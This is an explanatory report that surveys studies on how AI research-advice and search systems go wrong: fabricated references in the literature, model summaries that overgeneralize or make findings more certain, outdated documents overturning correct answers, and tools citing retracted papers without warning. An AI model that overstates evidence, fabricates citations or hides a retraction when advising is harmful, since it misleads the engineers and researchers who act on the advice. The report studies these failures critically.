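Fabricated references now also appear in the papers that these systems search. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from the preprint collections arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, and from PubMed Central, a collection of journal articles. They searched for each reference's title in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, then looked up the unmatched ones in Google Scholar.

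Some real references can't be matched to any existing paper because of typing errors or obscure sources. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the rate of unmatched references before chatbots were common as a baseline and treated the later excess as fabricated. This method estimates the rate for the whole literature but can't identify individual fake references. By August 2025, the estimated rate of fabricated references was 0.39 percent on arXiv, 0.21 percent on bioRxiv, 0.27 percent in PubMed Central and 1.91 percent on SSRN, which covers the social sciences and law. Assuming the trend continued to December, an estimated 146,932 fabricated references were added to the four collections in 2025.

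The problem has probably grown since. Tay cites a letter in *The Lancet* that reported far fewer cases in PubMed Central because its method was stricter. It found that the share of papers with a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Peer review doesn't reliably catch fabricated references. *HalluCitation Matters (2026)* identifies about 300 affected papers from leading conferences on language processing, a field that coding agents draw on heavily. When Zhao and colleagues followed bioRxiv preprints into journals, 85 percent of the fabricated references remained in the published versions.

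Discarding a few bad papers would not solve this, because in most of the affected papers only a small share of the references are fabricated. The immediate danger to a system like OpenScholar is limited, since it cites the papers in its collection and not the entries in their reference lists. But if a real paper says a method works and cites an invented study for it, a system could repeat the statement and cite the real paper. That citation would pass checks for existence and support, although nobody did the experiment.

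Checking whether a cited paper exists may also become less reliable. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries in Google Scholar that match no real publication and appear there only because other papers cite them. A tool that accepts any title listed in such an index will accept some of these. Tay warns that the safeguards in academic search tools depend on an index free of fake records.

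arXiv's main response is its one-year ban for unchecked model output, which Thomas Dietterich announced in May 2026 in a thread on the social network X. He reasoned that after such evidence "we can't trust anything in the paper", as Times Higher Education reported. Once the year is over, a peer-reviewed venue must accept the author's papers before arXiv will take them. The Next Web adds that a section chair has to confirm the moderators' evidence before a ban. To find suspect papers, arXiv uses a detection algorithm and complaints from readers, according to CERN Courier.

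Moderators were already catching some of these papers before the ban. Zhao and colleagues studied 30,981 submissions that arXiv had rejected, and by August 2025 the rate of fabricated references among them was 2.2 percent, several times the rate in accepted papers. But they estimate that 78.8 percent of the fabricated references still got through, which is unsurprising because moderators don't routinely check reference lists. The data end nine months before the ban, so they can't show whether the ban has made a difference.

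## When does a correctly cited paper still overstate the case?

A recommendation can cite a real paper for the right claim and still overstate the evidence. The system may broaden the paper's conclusion when summarizing it. The paper's own conclusion may go further than its experiments support. Or every paper on a method may be accurate, but the method looks better than it is because nobody published the failures. Comparing the advice with the cited abstract reveals only the first of these problems.

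The studies in this section compared the wording of texts or checked published results against better comparisons. None followed users who acted on an overstated claim.

### How "improved in this test" becomes "improves"

In one clinical trial, a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B summarized the trial's abstract by calling dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary left out the dose, the placebo and the 26 weeks, and presented a result from one trial as a general fact about the drug.

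The example comes from Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, who compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. The models summarized 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. Two experts classed a text's conclusions as broad if they did at least one of three things:

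- They described a whole category without a number or a word like "many" ("statins reduce heart attacks").
- They used the present tense, which extends a finding beyond the people studied.
- They recommended an action.

Advice can mislead an engineer when it leaves out the conditions behind the result it cites. Suppose a paper reports that a method improved accuracy by two points on one dataset, using a model with 100 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). A summary says that the method improves accuracy, and the advice says to use it. All three statements can cite the same paper, but only the first includes the model size, which an engineer whose model is a hundred times larger needs to judge whether the result applies. Because an advice system recommends actions, it matters whether its advice includes these conditions.

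These are the shares of texts with broad conclusions for the 100 medical abstracts:

| Text | Plain request for a summary | Request that also asked for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

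Peters and Chin-Yee counted departures from the original, which is a reasonable standard for a summary. They did not judge whether the broader conclusions were justified, and some may have been.

For the full articles, the paper also examined summaries that medical experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' conclusions were not significantly broader than those of the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models (GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek) as for the experts. The paper describes this as "nearly five times more likely", but when outcomes are common, a ratio of odds exaggerates the difference in probability. For example, ChatGPT-4o's rise from 20 to 65 percent in the table roughly triples the share of broad texts but multiplies the odds by about seven.

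Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude for summarizing science because none of the three versions they tested differed significantly from the original texts in how often it drew broad conclusions. The evidence is good for Claude 2, which drew such conclusions from 19 percent of the medical abstracts. It is weak for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which drew them at twice the rate of the abstracts themselves. ChatGPT-4.5, which they count among the models that overgeneralize, had almost the same rate, but only its difference from the abstracts was statistically significant. They also did not include Claude in their comparison with human experts.

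Telling models not to introduce any inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved slightly. The instruction didn't mention doses, samples or durations, which may explain why it didn't help, but not why it made the problem worse.

### Newer models still change the degree of certainty

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, ran a related test on newer models, measuring whether a rewritten text sounds more or less certain than its source. They used GPT-5.4 mini to compare the texts, and it agreed with the average human rating more closely than a typical individual rater did.

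In tests by Belem and colleagues, five models paraphrased sentences about scientific findings and changed the certainty in 38 to 64 percent of cases. With whole abstracts, the models changed fewer claims but usually made them more certain. They did this to 11 to 23 percent of claims, 3 to 11 times as often as they made claims less certain. The abstract scores have not been fully checked against human readers.

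Claude's advantage did not carry over to whole abstracts, where Claude Haiku 4.5 made 21 percent of claims more certain, compared with 11 percent for GPT-5.4 nano. Larger models also overstated findings when asked to rewrite them in the style of a newspaper. Claude Opus 4.7 raised the certainty of 32 percent of the findings, while GPT-5.4 raised it for 15 percent and lowered it for 31 percent. Newspaper style encourages bold wording, and the judge was an OpenAI model, so these figures can't be used to rank the models for research advice.

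The two studies also differ on remedies. Peters and Chin-Yee found that setting the temperature, which controls how random a model's wording is, to zero cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76 percent. Belem and colleagues found that the same setting increased changes in certainty. They had more success telling models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original certainty. This reduced the share of altered paraphrases from 51 to 40 percent and made increases in certainty about as common as decreases. Such an instruction is worth adding, although many paraphrases were still altered.

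Deep research systems often rewrite the same finding several times. When scientific sentences were rewritten five times, most of the change came in the first rewrite. But Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20 percent of radiology reports more certain after one rewrite and 40 percent after five.

Overstatement may start with a model reading a paper's conclusions too broadly. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, asked 432 people and two models to rate conclusions such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". Laypeople thought these unqualified statements applied more widely and were more credible than most scientists did, and ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 gave even higher ratings. A scientist may write such a sentence expecting colleagues to fill in the limits, but these ratings suggest that a model is less likely to do so.

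### When the authors claim too much

If a paper exaggerates its findings, an accurate summary will repeat the exaggeration. In *RIGOURATE*, James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) call a claim overstated if the paper's methods and results don't justify it, for example when a general statement rests on a few experiments. They used eight models to score 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of machine-learning papers for overstatement. The scores rose slightly, on average, when the models also read the peer reviews, so reviewers may notice some exaggerations that a model reading only the paper misses.

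Abstracts often state findings more strongly than the discussion sections of the same papers. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, used an OpenAI model to rate how strongly different sections of about 14,000 articles stated the main result. In six of eight journals, including those for electronics and healthcare, the discussion was the most cautious section. In the humanities and social science journals, the sections were about equally confident. All eight journals belong to one publisher, and no human readers checked the ratings. Still, a system that reads only abstracts probably gets one of the strongest versions of many findings.

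Machine-learning abstracts have also become less cautious. *SciZoom* (2026) counted words such as "may", "might" and "suggest", and found that they became 22.8 percent rarer after language models came into wide use. This could be because models remove such words when helping to write abstracts, but the count alone can't establish the cause.

### A retest of faster training methods

Comparing abstracts with discussions shows only how confident authors sound. Checking whether a reported gain is real requires repeating the experiment behind it. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) did this for optimizers, the procedures that adjust a network's parameters during training, in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. A coding agent that trains models could easily receive advice to switch optimizers, supported by a paper that reports a large gain.

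The standard optimizer for language models is AdamW, and papers on rival optimizers typically report that the rivals train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Wen and colleagues suspected that many of these papers had compared a carefully tuned new method with a poorly tuned AdamW. In a widely copied recipe for training a model of 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) made AdamW up to twice as fast. A speedup that large would eliminate the advantage of a rival reported to be twice as fast as the original recipe.

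The team tuned AdamW and ten rivals with equal care. They varied one setting at a time, kept any change that clearly helped, and repeated this until nothing improved. To measure a rival's speed-up, they estimated how many times as much data AdamW would need to reach the same loss as the rival, where loss is a measure of the model's prediction errors. If AdamW needs 1.4 times as much data, the rival's speed-up is 1.4.

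No rival method achieved more than about a 1.4-fold speedup over AdamW. Muon, Soap and similar methods did best, but their advantage shrank to about 1.1-fold for models with 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, they no longer improved scores on practical tests. After the longest training run, the AdamW model averaged 67.2 percent across ten tests and the Muon model 67.0 percent. The ranking could also change during training, so a paper that stops its comparison early may name the wrong winner.

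Researchers still dispute whether the advantage shrinks with size. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, tested Muon, Soap and a related method on models with 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. All three kept a speed-up of about 1.4 times with the right rules for adjusting the settings as models grow, but it quickly vanished with the wrong ones. Wen and colleagues had estimated their settings for the largest models from smaller ones, and checked the estimates with a full search only for AdamW. The other methods may therefore have been at a disadvantage at that size.

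Small tuning errors matter a lot because loss falls very slowly as training computation grows. Qiu and colleagues calculate that a 2 percent difference in loss can correspond to a 40 percent difference in estimated computation.

Both retests support a gain of about 1.4 for small models, not 2. An engineer who follows the advice to switch to Muon may well benefit, but probably by much less than the cited paper reports.

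### Weak baselines, lucky runs and favorable tests

A baseline is weak if it is untuned or outdated. *AutoTuneBench* (2026) gives an example from work on speeding up code, in which one program ran 10.6 times as fast as a naive starting version but only 2.03 times as fast as a reasonable one. Both figures are correct, but the larger one mostly reflects how slow the naive version was.

Weak baselines are common in some fields. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) cites a review by McGreivy and Hakim of 76 papers that claimed machine learning could solve a type of equation faster than standard numerical methods. Sixty of them understated how well the standard methods perform. The paper also cites a check of seven papers on improving models' reasoning, which found that the reported gains depended on scores for the original models that were well below those published elsewhere.

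Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, looked for the same problem in 885 peer-reviewed papers on learning from networks of connected items. In 67.1 percent of them, at least one method's score was significantly worse than a score another paper had already reported for it. Some of these cases are due to chance, because the papers contain about 31 results each on average and the analysis does not correct for making so many comparisons. The automatic extraction may also have matched some results from different test conditions. The share of individual results with a better published score was lower, at most 29.6 percent on any dataset.

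A single training run can also mislead, because training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples. Researchers fix these choices with a number called a seed, and a different seed gives a different result. In *MedForge-RSI* (2026), a system for detecting fake medical images achieved the study's best score, 87.0, with one seed, but scored 76.5 and 74.5 with two others. Its average, 79.3, was no better than that of a version that had learned nothing. In *Phantom Gains* (2026), a method for helping models improve themselves raised accuracy by 4 points with one seed and lowered it by about 3 points and 1 point with two others. A paper reporting only the first seed would have presented the method as an improvement.

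Authors can also choose tests that favor their method. Suppose a new method is no better than the old one and has an even chance of coming out ahead on each of ten datasets. It will win on about five, and a paper that reports only those datasets will seem to show a consistent improvement.

Researchers can also keep using poor tests out of habit. Ritzert found that many graph-learning papers still use small, old datasets with known flaws. In 57.3 percent of the papers that report results on one of these datasets, Cornell, no graph method beat the best known result from a plain neural network that ignores the graph's connections. Someone choosing a method for heavily connected data would learn little from such a test.

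### The failures nobody published

Even careful papers can mislead as a group if unsuccessful experiments never appear. Suppose ten teams try a method and it works for two of them. The success rate a reader sees depends on how many of the failures are published:

| Published results | Successes | Failures | Apparent success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 2 | 8 | 20% |
| The successes and half the failures | 2 | 4 | 33% |
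| The successes and one failure | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| Only the successes | 2 | 0 | 100% |

In the last row, a system that finds every relevant paper and quotes each one accurately will still report that the method has always worked. Searching longer won't help, because the eight failures are not in any collection. Even when a few failures do appear in the literature, the system may leave them out, since models cite less contrasting work than people do.

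Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, argues that AI systems will make this bias worse. The paper defines a "null result gap" as the share of hypotheses that the literature presents as successful minus the share that hold up. For psychology, it puts these shares at 92 and 36 percent, a gap of 56 points. The 36 percent comes from a project that repeated 100 studies, but the 92 percent is an assumption, and a failed repeat doesn't prove that the original finding was false. The paper gives rough estimates of 60 points for drug discovery and 35 for cancer biology, and none for machine learning.

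Chauhan expects AI to add to the bias in three ways: searches based on a hypothesis tend to find papers that support it, models turn mixed evidence into a confident story, and automated reviewers reward confident, novel claims. The paper assigns these effects multipliers of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, which multiply to about 2.18, and concludes that AI can roughly double the distortion.

The doubling is calculated, not measured. Chauhan chose the multipliers using loosely related studies as a guide and calls them first-order estimates. The 1.3 multiplier draws on Peters and Chin-Yee, who measured how broad claims were, not how positive they were. More importantly, the definition requires every multiplier to be at least 1, so the calculation can't show a system reducing the bias, as one that deliberately looked for failed replications might. The paper also uses the same name for a second quantity, 1.22,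 which it gets by multiplying 2.18 by the psychology gap.

The argument's starting point, that strong results are more likely to be published, is much better supported than the doubling. Chauhan cites a study of social science experiments in which strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than null results. A system that relies on published papers will inherit that bias unless it has another source of null results. No one has measured how much AI adds to it.

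### Five citations, one experiment

A long list of citations can overstate the support for a claim, because the papers may all depend on the same result. Suppose paper A tests a method and reports a success. Paper B mentions this in its introduction, paper C includes it in a survey, paper D copies A's numbers into a table, and paper E uses the method, citing A, without comparing it with anything. A system can accurately cite all five for the claim that the method works, although only one team tested it.

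Correctly cited papers can overstate the case when several of them report the same result. Suppose an experiment is three times as likely to succeed when the method works as when it doesn't. A reader who starts with even odds should be 75 percent confident after one success. Five independent successes would each multiply the odds by three, giving 243 to 1, or 99.6 percent confidence. If four of the five papers only restate the first one's result, the reader should still be 75 percent confident.

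Papers can also share evidence in less obvious ways, for example when ten of them test a method on the same dataset. If the dataset contains mislabeled examples or happens to suit the method, all ten can be wrong for the same reason, even if each team did its own analysis.

AI-written papers could add another kind of repetition. Chauhan describes a scenario in which one system cites another system's claim and the claim later reappears as confirmation, though no one has run a new experiment. The paper documents no example of the full cycle.

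Separate experiments can also overstate the case if only the successes are published. Chauhan's example is ego depletion, the idea that using self-control drains a limited supply of it. Many follow-up experiments seemed to support it, and review articles treated the effect as real. In 2016, a group of laboratories repeated the experiment under a preregistered plan and found little support for the effect. A system that retrieved only the earlier papers could cite a dozen of them accurately and still recommend a self-control program based on an effect that may not exist.

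## What happens when the cited work is out of date or retracted?

A paper can lead to bad advice if a better method has replaced the one it recommends, or if the paper has since been corrected or retracted. The studies in this section measure whether outdated documents change a model's answers and whether AI tools warn users about retracted papers. None followed people who acted on the advice.

### Why search can't separate old from current

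A paper's text doesn't change when later work overturns it. An embedding search compares that text with the question, so retraction doesn't change the paper's score. The work that replaced it usually covers the same subject in similar words, so the two papers rank close together. *TEMPS* (2026) explains that the models behind these searches never learned to make temporal distinctions. OpenScholar also uses citation counts, which tend to favor the older paper.

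A system that tried to avoid outdated work by always preferring the newest paper would sometimes give bad advice, because old results can still hold and new ones can be wrong. Developers in 2026 still merge search results with the formula that Cormack and colleagues published in 2009, while several recent optimizers improved on AdamW by much less than their papers had reported.

Models already favor passages with newer dates. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (2025) added invented publication dates to passages, left the text unchanged and had seven models rank the passages by relevance. All seven moved passages with newer dates up, which made the top half of the results 0.3 to 1.3 years more recent on average, depending on the model and the test.

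A system needs to track when a finding applies, which is different from when it was published. *TimelyRAG* (2026) describes a search method that stores both. The further the date in the question falls outside the period a document covers, the more the method lowers that document's score. This suits laws and product policies, which have official start and end dates, better than training methods, which have no official date on which they stop being the best choice.

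### When an outdated document overrides a correct answer

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) measured how easily an old document misleads a model that already knows the current answer. The study collected 317 reversals, in which newer official guidance had replaced an earlier recommendation: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in platform policy. One medical example is beta-blockers, which used to be routine after a heart attack for patients whose hearts still pump normally.

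Each model answered the question first without any documents, then again after reading one outdated document, which briefly stated the old recommendation and its year. The team counted only the questions that the model answered correctly the first time, so ignorance of the current answer can't explain the errors.

On the medical questions, the outdated document overturned 30 percent of the correct answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, and 37 percent of those from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B. The rates rose to 66 and 75 percent when the prompt told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with their stored knowledge. These higher rates partly reflect how closely the models follow instructions, but they still matter because developers build literature-based advice systems to rely more on retrieved papers than on the model's memory.

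When Ahmed and colleagues supplied the up-to-date medical document instead, no correct answer became wrong, and the models corrected 97 to 100 percent of their earlier mistakes. The errors with the outdated document were therefore not simply a result of having a document to read. The models readily follow the document they are given, so retrieval helps when that document is current and does harm when it is out of date.

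The next table shows the share of correct answers overturned in each subject when the prompt told the models to follow the document and labeled it "most current". The label made little difference beyond the instruction.

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
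| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |

Larger models were no safer overall, and in medicine they did worse. In a stress test of OpenAI's much newer GPT-5.5, one outdated document overturned 74 of 83 correct medical answers. It also overturned 12 of 46 correct answers in law and 2 of 18 in software, but those samples are too small to give a reliable rate.

Of the four subjects, software is the closest to the advice an engineer would ask for. Three of the four models in the table lost the smallest share of their correct answers on software, but the losses there still ranged from a sixth to a third. Without the instruction to follow the document, the two small models still lost 29 percent (Qwen) and 16 percent (Llama).

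None of the 317 reversals comes from machine-learning research, so the rates for research advice could be higher or lower. The makers of a software library usually name a replacement when they retire a function, but a training method falls behind gradually, in papers that may disagree with one another. The models in this test also read a single short document, whereas OpenScholar's model receives ten passages, some of which may come from newer work.

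### Dates, end dates and reranking

Ahmed and colleagues tested whether showing a model the dates is enough for it to choose the recommendation that applied at the time. They used 50 reversals for which an official source shows when the old recommendation stopped applying. Each model saw the same evidence twice, once with a question date before the change and once with a date after it, and chose between the old answer and the new one. In some versions of the prompt, the team also stated when the evidence stopped applying.

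The percentages below show how much more often a model chose the old answer before the change than after it. A model that always switched at the right time would score 100, and one that ignored the dates would score 0.

| Information in the prompt | Qwen 7B | Llama 8B | Qwen 72B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates only | 6% | 4% | 12% | 14% |
| End of validity stated in a sentence | 18% | 30% | 100% | 94% |
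| End of validity stated in a table | 42% | 28% | 100% | 100% |

Dates alone barely helped, but stating an end date in the prompt nearly solved the problem for the two large models. The model then only has to compare two dates, rather than recall or infer that something has changed.

Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, reports a similar pattern for corrections to European Union law. Five models saw the original and corrected versions of a passage side by side and chose the corrected one 53 percent of the time, close to chance. When labels gave the dates and identified the correction, the four larger models chose it in 99 to 100 percent of cases. The labels made the task very easy, but research papers seldom have similar ones.

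Recognizing that evidence is outdated may not be enough to prevent errors. When Ahmed and colleagues asked Llama 8B to classify 87 outdated and 87 current medical recommendations, it labeled all the outdated ones as superseded, but also 39 of the current ones. When a separate prompt told it to follow the outdated document, it failed on 35 of the 53 questions it could answer unaided.

Another approach is to keep outdated documents from reaching the model. Ahmed and colleagues built a date-aware reranker that scores each document like this:

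**score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 if the document has explicit wording about replacing earlier guidance**

Recency runs from 0 for the oldest year in the collection to 1 for the newest. Suppose a collection covers 2006 to 2026. A 2016 paper that answers the question almost exactly has a similarity of 0.85 and a recency of 0.5, so its score, the average of the two, is 0.675. A loosely related 2026 paper with a similarity of 0.60 scores 0.80 and ranks higher. The formula would therefore lower the rank of an old result that still holds.

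Each test question had one current and two outdated documents. When the documents had accurate dates, the reranker lowered the share of answers spoiled by outdated documents by 4.6 to 10 percentage points for Qwen 7B and GPT-4o in medicine and law, but 53 to 61 percent of answers still counted as spoiled. Without dates, its effect ranged from a 4-point improvement to a slight worsening. With wrong dates, it never selected the current document.

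### When the right evidence is there too

*Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 144 questions about changing facts in areas such as sports, finance and politics. The sources were web pages, not research papers. GPT-5.4 did best with live web search, answering 70.1 percent correctly.

The team then traced the errors of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They first gave the model only the right evidence, whether or not its search had found it, to see if it could answer. If it could, they tried again with the other pages from its search included. The most common problem was that the model could answer from the right evidence alone, but conflicting pages misled it. The benchmarks' reference answers also contained errors, 76 percent of which arose because the true answer had changed since the reference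 was written.

In a controlled test, three models received the right evidence mixed with different kinds of misleading documents:

| Documents added to the right evidence | GPT-5.4 mini | Qwen3.8 27B | GLM-4.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 70.1% | 64.2% |
| Outdated pages | 64.6% | 63.9% | 56.8% |
| Outdated pages and pages that answer a slightly different question | 55.6% | 61.8% | 51.4% |
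| The same, plus redated and fabricated pages | 43.1% | 43.1% | 34.8% |
| The same, with web addresses hidden | 34.0% | 34.7% | 28.6% |

One question was who has won the most Album of the Year awards. A 2026 page naming Taylor Swift as the leader among artists is newer than the correct evidence, but it leaves out producers and engineers, so it doesn't answer the question. Advice about methods can fail in the same way if a new paper reports the best result on a related task and the model mistakes that result for an update.

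Outdated pages lowered the models' scores by only 6 to 8 points here, far less than in the experiment by Ahmed and colleagues, probably because these models also had the right evidence. A literature search often won't provide that evidence. Most of the systems tested on research papers found well under half of the relevant ones, so a system can easily retrieve the old paper and miss the one that replaced it.

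Date-aware reranking did not help in this test. With only outdated pages added, it lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 2.1 points, a difference of one to three questions. The models may already have been using the dates, because accuracy fell by 7.3 points when Hu and colleagues swapped the dates of the correct and outdated pages. Swapping the web addresses of the correct and unreliable pages lowered accuracy by 23.6 points, so the models relied more on the apparent source than on the date.

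### Retracted papers

A retraction is the clearest signal that a paper is no longer safe to rely on, but models without a search tool usually fail to identify retracted papers. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) gave three such models the titles and abstracts of 161 widely discussed articles that journals had retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B described 82 percent of them as not retracted, Google's Gemma 3 27B 84 percent, and DeepSeek R1 88 percent.

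Even when a model correctly called a paper retracted, its explanation was often wrong. Models wrongly called sound articles retracted in only about 0.1 percent of answers about them. The models can't make up for not knowing about retractions by spotting bad research themselves. When Thelwall asked them to look for clear errors, Gemma reported some in nearly every article.

Retracted papers also remain in the collections that systems search. Gracia searched peS2o, a public collection of open-access research, for 38,422 papers that journals had retracted before December 2022, and estimated that it contains about 12,229 of them. For 79 percent of a checked sample, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. The check relied on a single AI model, and Gracia co-founded a company that sells tools for managing this kind of knowledge. The count covers retractions for any reason, including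 plagiarism and duplicate publication, which don't make a finding false.

OpenScholar searches peS2o. Asai and colleagues ran their published tests on the second version of peS2o, which ends in January 2023 and is the version Gracia examined. The released system uses the third version. Gracia did not count the retracted papers in that version, but it probably contains many of the same ones. OpenScholar also searches Semantic Scholar and the web, where it might find a retraction notice.

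Web access doesn't guarantee that an AI tool will warn users about a retracted paper. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested nine free tools between June and September 2025 in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*. For each of 15 retracted papers, they asked for an overview of the topic, relevant articles and a summary of the paper, then asked whether it had been retracted and why. ChatGPT 5 got everything right for eight papers, while SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, which are made for research, didn't get everything right for any.

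The requests for overviews and articles are the most similar to requests for advice. In these answers, the tools included between 2 (Microsoft Copilot) and 8 (SciSpace) of the 15 papers without a warning. A tool could also do well on these requests by not finding the paper.

In June 2025, *MIT Technology Review* ran a similar test with questions based on 21 retracted papers. According to the article's text in the AI Incident Database, Consensus cited 18 of them, Ai2's ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit 5, all without noting the retractions. ScholarQA is now part of Asta. Consensus has since begun using retraction data, so its result may be out of date.

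Whether a tool flags a retraction can depend on how much attention the retraction received. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, Tay tested one famous retraction and one that hardly anyone had discussed. ScholarQA mentioned the famous retraction, possibly because other papers in its index discussed it, but missed the little-discussed one. Undermind caught the little-discussed retraction but missed the famous one, because only its record for the little-discussed paper had "RETRACTED" in the title.

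A retraction label in the index may also fail to reach the user. The search page of scite, another research tool, marked the famous paper as retracted, but its assistant summarized the paper without a warning. When Tay uploaded a PDF with "RETRACTED" printed across its pages, none of the tools he tried mentioned the retraction in their summaries.

Some retracted findings remain in the papers that cite them. Gracia found that 53 percent of a random sample of retracted papers were cited in work published at least a year after the retraction. If one of those later papers repeats the finding as fact, a system can cite that paper without using the retracted original.

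Citing retracted work is a mild warning sign that justifies a closer look at a paper but not discarding it. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026) reports that journals later retracted 0.27 percent of biomedical papers that cited one retracted paper, compared with 0.035 percent of those that cited none. That is almost eight times the rate, but more than 99 percent of the papers in the first group were not retracted.

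### Scoring how a system handles retractions

Chauhan proposes a retraction-aware score, written R_a, for testing AI systems that do research:

**R_a = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) / (all citations that support a claim)**

If there are no supporting citations, the bottom number is set at 1. Citing a retracted paper to discuss its retraction doesn't lower the score. Suppose an answer has ten supporting citations, and two are to retracted papers with no warning:

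| Answer | Supporting citations | Retracted, without a warning | R_a |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 10 | 2 | 0.80 |
| With a warning added to one of the two | 10 | 1 | 0.90 |
| With ten sound citations added instead | 20 | 2 | 0.90 |
| With every citation removed | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

Adding sound citations raises R_a as much as adding a warning does, even though the advice still relies on both retracted papers. An answer with no citations gets a perfect score. R_a is therefore useful only alongside a measure of citation support.

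The average can also hide serious problems on individual topics. Chauhan estimates that a system citing broadly from PubMed or Semantic Scholar would often score about 0.998, because retractions are rare. Suppose a system writes 1,000 answers with ten citations each. If 990 answers cite no retracted papers and the other ten, all on one disputed treatment, each cite two, the average is 0.998, but the answers about that treatment score only 0.80. Chauhan therefore considers the score most informative on contested or fraud-prone topics.

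### Revised papers, withdrawn papers and old settings

The R_a score relies on the Retraction Watch database and on Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications. Both mainly record publishers' actions, so the score may miss changes to an arXiv preprint. It also can't detect evidence that has been superseded but not retracted, which is probably the more common problem in machine learning.

Suppose the first version of a preprint reports a gain of five points, but the authors later find a bug and the third version reports a gain of only one. A system that stored only the first version will keep recommending the method based on the five-point gain. A system that stores every version can confuse them, because their texts are nearly identical. In *VersionRAG* (2025), ordinary retrieval answered only 55 percent of questions about a specific version correctly, because it mixed passages from several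 versions. A system that tracked the versions answered all of these questions correctly.

Withdrawn preprints are harder to handle because the right advice depends on why they were withdrawn. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) found about 2,600 withdrawn mathematics articles on arXiv, including 33 whose authors withdrew them because someone else had already published the result. Such a result may still be true, and a system should cite the earlier paper instead. Only 12 of the 26 articles the study could use identified that earlier work. The source files of all 26 could still be downloaded, so a system could read one without seeing the withdrawal notice.

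When a paper is withdrawn because of mistakes, the notice may not explain what went wrong. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a comment that mentions only "some mistakes". A system that reads this comment can avoid the paper, but it can't determine whether the error affects the setting it was about to recommend.

Advice tuned to older models or hardware carries no notice that it is out of date. An AI system could advise an engineer building a search assistant today to give the model at most ten passages, accurately citing 2024 tests by Asai and colleagues that nobody has corrected. But that limit was specific to one small Llama model. Similarly, a paper may recommend a small batch size only because the graphics cards used had little memory. That recommendation is out of date for anyone with newer equipment, even though the measurements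 remain correct.

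## Does following the advice lead to better results?

Coding agents have done better on several tasks with advice from research papers than without it, but most of these results come from a company that sells such advice. For human researchers, the evidence is nearly all opinion. Some studies collect users' opinions of a system's suggestions, and others evaluate the criticism a system writes. Only a few measure what happened after an agent used what it had found.

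### What researchers thought of Omakase's suggestions

Siangliulue and colleagues tested three successive versions of Omakase, which suggests actions based on a researcher's project documents. In the eight-week email trial, 28 researchers received 383 emails recommending papers. The median click rate was 9.0 percent, compared with 4.5 to 5.8 percent for an earlier recommendation system. Twelve of the 28 never clicked a link or edited the document that described their interests. Eight of the 13 researchers interviewed found the emails helpful.

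Ten researchers with ties to the Allen Institute spent 15 to 20 minutes reading suggestions about their own projects. Most found something useful, and one saw points they "might not have thought about" even after reviewing the literature themselves.

The final version went to 11 researchers from outside. For each of 12 questions about their project, they rated Omakase's suggestions and two sections that they had picked from the deep research report behind them. The analysis covers ten people, because one had submitted documents in the wrong order. These are the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7:

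| Quality rated | Omakase | The report section they expected to be most useful | The higher-rated of two sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 5.87 | 5.22 | no significant difference from Omakase |
| Actionability | 6.01 | 4.15 | 4.75 |
| Timeliness | 5.50 | 4.88 | no significant difference from Omakase |

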